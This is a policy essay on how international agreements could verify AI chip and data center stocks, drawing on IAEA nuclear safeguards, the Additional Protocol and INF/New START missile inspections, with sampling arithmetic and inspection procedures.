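| 1,000 | about 46,500 | about 558,000 |
| 16 | about 2.9 million | more than the number of chips |

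The top rows are encouraging because inspectors could have a 90% chance of noticing that 100,000 chips were missing by checking about one registered chip in 44,000. The bottom row uses the largest number of chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites. At that level, sampling would no longer save inspectors much work.

One round of inspections a year is probably too few. The AI counterpart of conversion time is how long the missing chips would need to finish a forbidden training run. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, and 100,000 would take about three days. Monthly inspections might detect the loss of 10,000 chips in time. A group of 100,000 could finish the run before the next inspection, though inspectors would still learn that the chips were missing.

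The formula also counts every missing chip equally, but a cheater would take the most powerful ones. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips each count as about 2.5 H100s, so roughly 40,000 of them match the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s. Detecting that 40,000 chips were missing from the whole stock would take about 1,160 checks. If inspectors treated those two models as a separate group, as the IAEA does with similar items, they would need about 145 checks, because the table lists only about 2.5 million of these chips.

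Inspectors also have to draw their sample from all the sites, so they could not save much travel by checking more chips at fewer sites. If they visit only half the data centers, they have at most a 50% chance of catching a diversion from a single site, however many serial numbers they check at the ones they visit.

Honest record-keeping mistakes could cause more trouble than the arithmetic suggests. Chips fail, technicians swap them, and somebody forgets to update the record. Suppose one entry in a thousand is wrong. In 4,650 checks, inspectors would then expect to find four or five chips absent from their registered places even if nobody had cheated, and about seven if 10,000 chips really were missing. They could not tell those results apart without tracing each absent chip. This uncertainty would come from bookkeeping, which owners can improve, whereas the uncertainty for bulk plutonium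 comes from measurement.

However good the bookkeeping, random checks can find only chips that are missing from the declared stock, not chips that nobody ever declared.

### Who has the chips now?

The register would need a starting point, but the public record is incomplete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million, about 78%, to named companies. Another 1.12 million went to Chinese companies that the data do not name individually. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known owners and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would still leave something like a million unexplained, which is enough for a hundred hidden groups of 10,000.

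Concentrated ownership should make AI chips easier to account for. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If these five companies disclosed their holdings, most of the register could be filled in quickly. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, though the figure is considerably uncertain. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to register, because declaring them would mean admitting they were smuggled.

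A list of who owns AI chips doesn't show where the chips are or who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track physical location, and it assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they train their models on. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of chip use by five leading developers, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

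Outside estimates are also far too rough to serve as the accounts. In March 2026, after Amazon disclosed sales volumes, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of the company's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. That correction of about 1.1 million chips was 110 times as large as a 10,000-chip violation. An agreement would need the manufacturers' production records, which inspectors would check at the factory.

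Growth in computing capacity would shrink the gap as a share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that world computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued and every new chip entered the register, chips from before the agreement would make up about 30% of total capacity after one year and 9% after two. Older chips also wear out or become outdated within several years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stock hidden in 1990 is about as dangerous now as it was then. But growth elsewhere would not reduce the computing power of unregistered chips while they last, and better training methods could make them more useful.

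### Would it cost more than nuclear inspections?

Baker's cost comparison uses IAEA figures from 2019 and 2020, when the agency made about 2,900 field inspections a year. Baker estimated that there were 100 to 1,000 large data centers, with fewer holding advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a slightly higher 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. With 2,900 inspections a year, inspectors could visit each of those data centers between two and nine times annually.

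The number of checks needed looks manageable too. Baker estimates that the IAEA's inspectors examined about 140,000 items a year, assuming 250 in a typical inventory, and they also verified 25,000 seals. For chips, Baker deliberately assumed a very large stock of 2.5 billion. Detecting 100,000 missing chips would then take 58,000 checks a year, and detecting 10,000 would take 580,000. With the stock of late 2025, even monthly rounds of checks to detect 10,000 missing chips would add up to fewer than the IAEA's 140,000 a year.

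Inspections also interrupt production. Baker assumed that nuclear plants lose two days a year to them, or about 0.002% of the world's economic output. For chips, Baker assumed that each check put 100 chips out of use for a day and that AI chips produced all of the world's economic output. The loss was still only 0.006%. It stays small because inspectors need to check only about 2.3/M of the chips, however large the stock becomes. When M is 10,000, that share is 0.023%.

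Baker warns against treating these figures as robust predictions. They leave out the cost of developing and building secure identifiers, and they depend on inspectors being able to monitor chip factories without interrupting them. Testing a chip for tampering could also take much longer than reading its number. Even so, the margins are wide enough that the cost of inspections is unlikely to prevent an agreement.

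### Factories, resale and rented chips

Chips are easiest to count when they are new, because very few companies can make them. Uranium mines and nuclear plants are spread much more widely. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks in chip production. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for the large majority of AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

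Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the parties could track every new chip from fabrication to installation, and could halt production if tracking failed. They think a secret factory for leading chips is infeasible today. Their engineering argument is persuasive, but the plan depends on the countries that host the factories. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed, so Chinese factories would have to accept the same monitoring as TSMC.

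Chips become harder to track once they are sold. Owners replace them every few years, while the old ones are still useful. A resale market would send registered chips to many smaller buyers, each of whom would have to update the register and admit inspectors. Baker would restrict where data-center chips may go, but concedes that consumer chips might need extra rules to avoid becoming a loophole.

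A chip can also serve a forbidden purpose without being moved. A state has to remove plutonium from a declared plant to use it in a bomb, which leaves a gap in the accounts. But a developer can rent chips in another country and run a training job on them over the internet while every chip stays at its recorded location. Uranium enriched to 4% also stays at 4% until someone enriches it further. Inspectors can therefore learn a good deal about what uranium can be used for by measuring it, but they can't learn this about chips by counting them.

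## How do inspectors find facilities that nobody declared?

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, about 20 miles south of Baghdad, to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared there. They visited two research reactors, a small laboratory that made fuel, and a storage facility. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site.

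In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. One project used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter atoms get through slightly faster. That project occupied three large buildings from 1982 to mid-1987, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Another used electromagnetic separation, in which a magnetic field bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply. The inspectors had no routine right to enter these buildings. The press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the IAEA had no hard information.

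Iraq's nuclear program was exposed only after a US-led coalition defeated the country in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers than they had anywhere else. A United Nations report on one inspection describes how Iraqi staff had hurriedly scattered nuclear material across the country to hide it, and how inspectors were still listing several hundred tonnes of it late that year.

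### Why inspectors looked only at declared material

States that join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a template from the early 1970s. The template, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, so Iraq broke its agreement by hiding some. But the IAEA builds its inventory from the state's own report and examines the designs of the plants the state lists. During routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" inside those plants. Mines and ore processing are exempt, and full accounting starts only when the material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich.

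Baker lists four explanations that experts have given for this design, usually with little evidence. In these accounts, negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they thought most states could not build a complete set of such plants. They also thought that governments would never accept inspectors roaming their territory and that the IAEA had no good way to search. Iraq disproved the first assumption, and the others became less true over time.

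The template did allow the IAEA to request extra access through a special inspection if the state's information and the results of routine inspections were together not enough for it to do its job. In practice, governments came to see special inspections as appropriate only when the agency already had credible evidence of a violation. To enter a building, inspectors therefore needed evidence that they could often get only by going inside. The IAEA has rarely used this power. It carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992, at the government's request, and demanded one in North Korea in 1993.

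North Korea had declared that it separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples in 1992, and laboratories measured how much americium-241 they contained. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. The results pointed to several rounds of separation over several years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs also showed two places where it seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended it, but it never allowed the special inspection.

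### What the Additional Protocol added

After Iraq, the IAEA found that it already had powers it had not been using. It began asking for the designs of new plants earlier, taking environmental samples and buying satellite images. Other changes needed each state's consent. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which states can sign in addition to the first. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US national laboratory PNNL, also credits these changes to experience in North Korea and in South Africa, which had dismantled its bombs and then let inspectors work out what it had made.

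| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also mines, closed plants, other buildings on nuclear sites, related research, and factories for equipment such as centrifuges |
| Where inspectors can go | Strategic points in declared plants; elsewhere only by special inspection | Also any building on a nuclear site, the other declared places, and suspected locations elsewhere |
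| Usual minimum notice | 24 hours | 24 hours, or 2 hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting |

The two-hour rule deals with the problem at Tuwaitha. Inspectors who have come to check a reactor can ask to see the building across the road on two hours' notice, which is too little time for anyone to empty it. Governments wanted at least that much notice partly because the officials escorting inspectors might not have access to every building.

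Access away from declared places is more limited. Inspectors can ask to go anywhere, but at first they may only take environmental samples. If the samples don't settle the question, they can look around and use radiation detectors. A state that cannot provide access must try to satisfy the agency another way, such as by letting it take samples at an adjacent location.

### What a swipe can show

Enrichment plants handle uranium as a gas, and a little always leaks. It reacts with moisture in the air and settles as fine dust on floors and pipes, where cleaning rarely removes all of it. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, seals the cloth in a bag and sends it to a laboratory. The IAEA runs one near Vienna and can draw on a network of 26 qualified laboratories, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

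A particle of uranium dust a thousandth of a millimeter across contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium, about 70 million of them are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, compared with about nine billion in uranium enriched to 90%. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, can easily tell the two apart.

Laboratories measure particles one at a time because an average over the whole sample would hide the few enriched ones. If a cloth picked up a million particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 90%, the average share of uranium-235 on the cloth would rise by only about 0.0001 percentage points.

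An enriched particle proves that someone enriched uranium, but not necessarily in the building where inspectors found it. At four locations in and around Tuwaitha in 1991, samples repeatedly contained 93% enriched uranium whose isotopes did not match those of the uranium France had supplied. This ruled out the French uranium as the source but did not identify the actual source. Particles can also be carried in from elsewhere. When inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran in 2003, Iran blamed secondhand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the IAEA later found evidence that largely supported this. Laboratories are working on ways to date individual particles, which would help with such disputes, but inspectors would still need to know which building to sample.

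### Judging a whole country

To decide where to look, IAEA analysts compare a state's declarations with satellite images, trade data, published material and inspection results. They also work out every plausible route the state could take to obtain material for a bomb, including routes through secret plants. They estimate how long each route would take, using a model of an undeclared plant with standard processing times. Routes that would take two years or less count as "near term", and shorter routes get more attention.

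If a state has an Additional Protocol and analysts find no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Without a protocol, the agency's conclusion normally covers only declared material. Once it has drawn the broader conclusion, the IAEA can carry out fewer routine inspections, because diverted material is less useful to a state with no secret plant to process it.

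By June 2026, 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026). Six more had protocols under other kinds of agreement when the IAEA counted in 2025, which would bring the total with protocols to 146. For 2025, the agency drew the broader conclusion for only 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). In 2021 it was still evaluating 60 of 132, so the share under evaluation has hardly changed.

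### The record, and who supplied the tips

Safeguards have a good record at declared plants, but Baker found that the IAEA had repeatedly failed to notice secret ones. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under comprehensive agreements, and ordinary safeguards did not alert the IAEA to any of these programs. The IAEA also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea.

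The Additional Protocol has a better record but a much shorter one. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while under a protocol. The strongest test came in Iran, where inspectors took swipe samples at three suspected sites and found processed uranium at all of them. In 2025 the agency's board found Iran in noncompliance over undeclared locations (IAEA, 2026). The record doesn't show whether the lack of other cases means that the protocol deters cheating or that governments planning to cheat don't sign it, since it is voluntary.

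Baker also asked how the IAEA came to investigate secret facilities in four countries. In Iraq, the agency was using its postwar powers. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own processes. Baker thinks it more likely that the IAEA learned of Iran's first two secret facilities from US intelligence than from the dissident group usually credited with exposing them.

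The objection to an international agency relying on states' intelligence is that states have interests of their own. They choose what to share and when, and they may never report an ally. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, and Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about it only afterward. Inspectors never saw the building intact, and the IAEA took several more years to conclude that it had "very likely" been a reactor.

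Inspectors can protect themselves better against false tips than against missing ones, because they can check a tip they receive but not one that an intelligence agency withholds. In 2003 the IAEA found that documents the United States had given it, which seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger, were forged. Intelligence agencies involve the IAEA because other governments are more likely to believe a finding that inspectors have confirmed than one state's accusation.

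### Looking for undeclared data centers

An AI agreement that let inspectors into only the listed data centers would repeat the arrangement at Tuwaitha. Negotiators could instead copy the protocol and let inspectors enter any building on a declared campus with two hours' notice, and suspected sites elsewhere with 24 hours' notice. A stronger version would resemble the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections.

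An operator given a day's notice probably couldn't remove the hardware before inspectors arrived. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kg, so 10,000 chips come in roughly 160 tonnes of servers, plus their cooling and power equipment. But the operator could stop the work and erase the storage in much less than a day, so inspectors might find an undeclared data center and never learn what its chips had computed.

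AI inspectors would lack an advantage that uranium inspectors have, because computation leaves no residue to swipe. A chip shows no trace of a forbidden training run afterward, and its heat and power use stop when the work does. Baker lists this among the main differences between the two fields. Monitoring devices could record what chips do while they run, but nobody will have installed any at a site that inspectors don't know about.

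Finding an undeclared data center would also be weaker evidence of wrongdoing than finding an undeclared nuclear plant. A state rarely has an innocent reason to hide a nuclear plant, but a company might fail to report a data center through carelessness, and a government might hide one because it is used for ordinary military work. An agreement would have to treat failure to declare a site as a violation in itself and set rules for military sites.

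To find undeclared data centers, Baker suggests tracking purchases of the equipment needed to build and run them, as well as using satellites and short-notice visits. Nuclear inspectors have caught inconsistencies by checking purchases. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped further deliveries after Israel destroyed the suspected reactor.

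To find undeclared AI data centers, inspectors could compare manufacturers' sales with the chip register and ask about any buyer of thousands of chips who had no declared data center. They could check sales of network switches, transformers and cooling systems the same way. The method would work best where the seller and the buyer are in different countries and have no reason to lie for each other. Smugglers who buy through middlemen would make it less reliable, and a state that makes its own chips could falsify both sets of records.

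Staff could also report what they know. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear center, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside it. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. His evidence was detailed and persuasive, but it came about two decades after Israel is thought to have built its first bombs. An AI agreement could offer informants rewards, asylum and a confidential way to reach inspectors. Inspectors would still be unwise to treat silence from a repressive state as evidence of compliance. Informants might also have trouble proving what they say, because a computer log is easier to forge than a particle of enriched uranium.

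The remaining source is national intelligence. In an agreement between the United States and China, each could rely on its own agencies, so it would matter less to them that this intelligence comes from states with a stake in the outcome. Smaller parties would have to take one rival's word against the other's unless neutral inspectors could check the claims.

Inspection powers would be easier to include at the start than to add later. The IAEA could adopt swipes and satellite images quickly because existing agreements allowed them. But each government had to decide separately whether to accept the protocol, and 47 states with safeguards agreements still had no protocol in force in mid-2025, 28 years after the board approved the model. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system whose powers can expand without a new treaty. The negotiators of the 1970s avoided that kind of flexibility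 because states could also use it to weaken the system.

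## What did inspectors do under the missile treaties?

Under the missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, whereas the IAEA inspects on behalf of all its member states. Each side's officers counted the missiles that threatened their own country. Before 1988, neither side had a treaty right to enter the other's missile bases. American negotiators had been asking for on-site inspections for more than 30 years, according to the official history *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993). Soviet leaders had usually dismissed the idea as a cover for spying.

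The first step toward these inspections was the Stockholm Document of 1986, in which 35 countries agreed to let small teams of foreign officers observe large military exercises. It led to only five short-notice inspections in 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty that December, and Harahan counts more than 340 inspections that they could carry out in its first full year.

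By then the Soviet Union was willing to accept more inspection than the United States wanted. Early in 1987, the United States had proposed inspections of suspicious sites almost anywhere. When Soviet negotiators began to agree, American intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers realized that Soviet officers would be walking around American buildings too, and the United States dropped the proposal. Under the final treaty, inspectors could visit only listed sites.

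### How inspectors verified the INF ban

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy about 2,700 ground-launched missiles and their launchers. Inspectors had a different job at each stage.

| Inspection | When | What inspectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | First 60 days, from July 1, 1988 | Counted the missiles and launchers at each listed site and compared them with the declared numbers |
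| Elimination | 1988–1991 | Watched crews destroy missiles and launchers |
| Closeout | After a site gave up its missiles | Checked that no banned equipment or activity remained |
| Short-notice | 1988–2001 | Went back to current and former sites to look for banned missiles |
| Portal monitoring | 1988–2001 | Watched the gates of one plant in each country around the clock |

For the baseline inspections, teams of ten Americans could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites, many of them in Western Europe. Five allied governments had to consent separately because the United States had put missiles or related equipment on their territory.

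During the elimination phase, crews burned missiles, blew them up or launched them while foreign inspectors watched. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s, the missiles that had most worried Western Europe, in May 1991. But inspectors never saw anyone destroy a warhead. The treaty let both countries keep the warheads and adapt them for other weapons, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains.

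Each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Inspectors flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site they wanted to see. Their hosts had nine hours to get them there.

Once the missiles were gone, a total ban was fairly simple to verify, because any SS-20 would have been a violation and inspectors didn't have to work out whether it was a permitted one. An agreement on AI chips would almost certainly allow millions of them, so in this respect it would be more like START I and New START, which let each side keep a limited number of weapons.

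### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s at a plant in Votkinsk, in the Ural region. After the ban, the plant continued to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. One stage of the SS-25 looked very much like a stage of the SS-20, so banned missiles could have left the plant labeled as SS-25s. The United States therefore kept up to 30 inspectors living near the gates. The Soviet Union posted its own team in Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

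Inspectors could not move freely through either plant. At Votkinsk they watched the exits, patrolled the perimeter and examined vehicles large enough to hold a missile. They could measure the missile canisters and have a few of them opened each year. Later they had an X-ray machine that showed part of the missile through the canister wall. In March 1990 the two governments quarreled over how to operate it, and the plant shipped several missiles without X-rays before the governments settled the dispute. The hosts had agreed to inspection but still had a problem with a machine that could reveal more than the treaty required.

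American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009, in the later years under START I. New START had no permanent posts. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This was cheaper and less intrusive than a permanent post, but notices only help track the missiles that the factory reports.

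### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

Inspectors faced a similar problem at bases, where an SS-20 might sit inside an SS-25's canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how they told the two missiles apart by counting neutrons. Plutonium gives off neutrons because some of its atoms split on their own. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, so the neutron readings around their canisters differed. Inspectors could take readings outside a closed canister and compare them with readings from a known missile. This let them identify the missile while learning little about how its warheads worked.

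Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, since no measurement can show in advance, to the satisfaction of all experts, that a model will do harm. That is a serious obstacle for a rule about what models can do. It matters less for a rule about chips, because inspectors can physically examine a chip without predicting its use, just as the SS-20 test did not require them to predict how anyone would use the missile.

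### One New START inspection, step by step

Under New START, inspectors had to verify how many warheads the other side had deployed as well as how many missiles. In preparation, each side told the other twice a year how many warheads it had deployed in total and how many were on missiles at each base, as the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains. Between those updates, each side notified the other when a missile moved or changed status, for example by going into storage.

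A government gave at least 32 hours' notice of an inspection, without naming the base. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol* sets out most of the next steps. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the site and the type of inspection. Within another hour, restrictions had to take effect at the base. Its staff could not move missiles out, begin adding or removing warheads, or send away any closed vehicle big enough to hide a missile. The hosts had 24 hours to bring the team to the site.

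At the base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile was carrying. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the freeze ended for the others. If the missile was in a silo, a satellite receiver confirmed that the hosts had driven the team to the right one. The inspectors had sealed the receiver earlier to prevent tampering on the way. They then watched the silo from no more than 50 meters away while the crew opened it.

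A missile's warheads ride in cone-shaped reentry vehicles, which protect them as they fall back through the atmosphere. Inspectors first checked that the work area held no other warheads, then watched or sealed the exits. The crew could then cover the cones out of the inspectors' sight. Each inspector could look at the covered front section for up to 15 minutes from no more than five meters away. The inspectors counted the cones and checked the area again, in case someone had taken one off and hidden it.

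Sometimes the hosts might say that an object on the missile was not nuclear. They could prove this with a neutron detector, using a threshold based on the natural background:

threshold = B + 4√B

Here B is the average of two background counts. If B is 400, the threshold is 480, and the average of two readings from the object could not exceed it. Random variation alone would put a harmless object above the threshold about once in 30,000 tests. Under the treaty, inspectors used the detector only to rule objects out and counted every cone as a warhead, so they never had to prove that a covered cone contained a real one.

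The team recorded its findings in a report, and both sides could add statements about anything they disputed. If the count did not match the declaration, the inspectors could only report the discrepancy. The governments could take the question to a joint commission that was supposed to meet at least twice a year.

Inspectors also read the missile's unique identifier, a permanent mark that the owner applied with its own technology and repeated on the missile's canister if there was one. Notifications could therefore specify which missile had moved, and inspectors could later check whether it was in the right place. At the base, they read the identifiers of the deployed missile they had chosen and all the spare missiles.

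### Why 18 visits a year were useful

Each country could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons, like the one just described, and eight were "Type Two" visits to sites with only non-deployed weapons. Both countries used all 18 in 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Together they had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when they suspended visits because of the pandemic. Their combined maximum for the first nine treaty years was 324, so they had used almost all of their allowance. Inspections never resumed, but the two countries continued to send notifications and had exchanged 25,449 by February 2023, or about six a day since the treaty began.

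Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but the hosts' declarations made each inspection more informative. Suppose inspectors find four warheads on a missile that the hosts have just declared to carry three. They have caught either a violation or a serious mistake, whereas without the declaration they would have learned only that this missile carries four. The hosts could not easily avoid this by declaring four, because the figures for individual missiles also had to fit the total they had previously reported for the base. To hide extra warheads, they had to falsify at least one of those figures without knowing which missile the inspectors would choose.

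How well this worked depended on how widely a country cheated. Imagine a force of 400 missiles, with inspectors checking ten at random in a year:

| Missiles with extra warheads | Chance of finding at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 10% |
| 40 | about 66% |
| 100 | about 95% |

One extra warhead on each of 40 missiles would equal about 2.6% of the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. Over two years, inspectors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of those missiles. Inspections were therefore much better at deterring widespread cheating than at catching a handful of extra warheads. The 88% figure assumes that nobody could swap warheads after learning which base the inspectors had chosen, which is why the one-hour freeze mattered.

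Russia stopped providing the data in 2023. In its report on 2024, the U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. But it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads, and thought it might have exceeded that number slightly for part of the year. Satellites and other intelligence could still rule out a large buildup, but they could not replace declarations and inspections for detecting a small excess. The department conceded that restoring both would not have removed all the uncertainty.

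Baker found no known major failure in the INF, START I or New START verification systems. This is a good record, though successful cheating might never have been discovered.

### What a data center inspection could copy

An AI agreement could start with the same kind of baseline. Each party would declare its large data centers, the layout of each building, and the number and identifiers of the chips in each rack (the cabinet that holds the servers). Inspectors would then visit every site. The INF teams had 60 days to inspect 161 sites. At that pace, inspecting the 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts in the 2023 estimate would take between four and 16 months.

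Later visits could follow the same sequence as New START inspections. Inspectors would arrive in the country, name a data center and trigger a ban on moving servers. The operator would hand over the current declaration for every rack, and the inspectors would choose several to open. Some of Nvidia's racks hold 72 AI chips, so a site with 10,000 chips might have about 140 racks. Inspectors could count that many in an afternoon, though checking every identifier would take longer.

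Identifiers on the racks alone would be quicker to read, but an operator could remove chips from a rack and leave its identifier in place. Identifiers on the chips, each recorded with a rack number, would be better for tracking. New START let owners make their own identifiers because a missile is hard to replace with a convincing fake. Factories make chips by the million, so chip identifiers would need much stronger protection against copying.

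New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Russia had about 35 sites open to inspection when the treaty began, so American inspectors could visit the equivalent of half of them each year. Matching that rate for 1,000 data centers would require 500 visits a year. The IAEA makes several times as many, so that number isn't prohibitive, but 18 visits a year would leave most of the data centers unvisited for decades.

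If owners replaced a stock of 20 million chips every four years, they would also have to report almost 14,000 replacements a day, compared with six notifications a day under New START. Software could handle that volume if both governments trusted it and operators kept their records up to date.

### Guarding the gates of chip plants

Portal monitoring seems well suited to AI chips because few plants make them, and inspectors could compare a plant's declared output with what came through the gates. But they would have to search almost everything that left, including employees' bags, because chips are so small. At Votkinsk, inspectors could ignore anything too small to contain a missile, and an SS-20 was more than 16 meters long. About 60 H100 processors fit on one silicon wafer, and a standard carrying box holds 25 wafers, so the processors for a 10,000-chip data center could leave a factory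 in seven boxes if every processor worked.

Packaging plants look like a better place for the main inspection post. Workers there join each processor to its high-bandwidth memory, which makes the finished product larger and easier to recognize. Inspectors could count the processors that came in and compare that number with the finished chips and scrap that went out. They would still want some monitoring at the factories that make the processors, in case some went to a secret packaging plant.

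Factories that make AI chips may also make processors for phones and other products, which is a version of the SS-25 problem. An X-ray that showed the memory stacks might distinguish AI chips from the other processors without revealing the circuits in detail. The manufacturer would probably object to an instrument with higher resolution, as the Soviet Union objected to how inspectors wanted to use theirs at Votkinsk. A rule based on memory stacks would encourage companies to design AI chips without them.

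The location of the plants is a bigger problem. Votkinsk and Magna were in the two parties' own countries, so each party could retaliate if the other shut its inspectors out. The most important AI chip factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Taiwan would be unlikely to admit Chinese government inspectors, and Beijing would resist any agreement that treated Taiwan as a separate state. Inspectors from an international body might be more acceptable, but someone would still have to negotiate their access.

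### Where the comparison breaks down

Both governments accepted inspectors partly because each could inspect the other. The INF Treaty opened four times as many Soviet sites as American ones, but each side still had plenty to inspect. In AI, American companies own most of the world's computing capacity and Chinese companies only a small share, so the United States would open far more to inspection than it could inspect in return. It might still agree if it worried enough about hidden Chinese data centers, but a list of declared sites would do little to reveal them.

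The missiles also belonged to governments, which could order their own soldiers to open a silo. But private companies are driving AI development, as Fujimoto and Benz note. A cloud company may have hundreds of customers in one building, none of whom agreed to foreign inspections when they rented its computers. Many American-owned data centers are in other countries, whose governments would also have to consent to inspections, as European governments had to for the American missiles on their soil.

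Missile forces changed slowly enough for inspectors to use the same procedures for years. AI companies may rebuild a data center for a new generation of chips before diplomats finish amending the rules for the previous generation. Negotiators could partly solve this by letting a joint commission update technical details without ratifying a new treaty each time, as New START's commission could.

The freeze is the hardest part of New START to copy. It worked because a crew can't remove several warheads and hide the evidence in an hour, but a data center's operator can stop a forbidden training run within seconds. An agreement could forbid operators from deleting their records once inspectors name the site. That would help only if the data center had been keeping records that its owner couldn't alter since well before the inspectors arrived.

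## Can equipment keep watch between inspections?

A data center's records are useful evidence only if the owner can't rewrite them before inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors have long had the same worry, because they are away from most sites most of the time. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear sites, or roughly two per site. In the months between visits, inspectors rely on seals, cameras and automatic instruments to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that an item or stock has not changed since they last verified it.

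### Seals and tags

The simplest device is a metal seal, a small cap in two halves. Agency staff photograph random marks on the inside of the cap before it is used. After measuring what is in a container, an inspector threads a wire through the lid, tucks the ends inside the cap and snaps it shut. On a later visit the inspector cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one to Vienna, where staff open it and compare the marks with the photograph. If the marks match and the cap is undamaged, probably nobody has opened the lid.

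Fiber-optic seals are quicker to check. They use a bundle of thin plastic light guides instead of a wire. Closing the seal cuts some of the guides at random, so light sent in at one end comes out at the other in a pattern unique to that seal, which the inspector can check on the spot. Electronic versions send pulses of light around the loop and log the time of any break.

A seal doesn't show what is in a container or whether someone got in through the back, so inspectors measure the contents before sealing it and later examine the walls as well as the lid. Laboratory teams have defeated many types of seal in tests, which is one reason to use cameras as well. According to Baker, the IAEA verified about 25,000 seals a year around 2020.

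A tag identifies an object. For the missile treaties, American laboratories developed one made of clear resin containing tiny reflective crystals. Inspectors can light it from several directions and photograph the glints, but nobody, including the manufacturer, can reproduce the pattern. A matching pattern shows that this is the object they tagged before, provided nobody could have moved the tag to another object, but it doesn't show whether the owner has changed anything inside.

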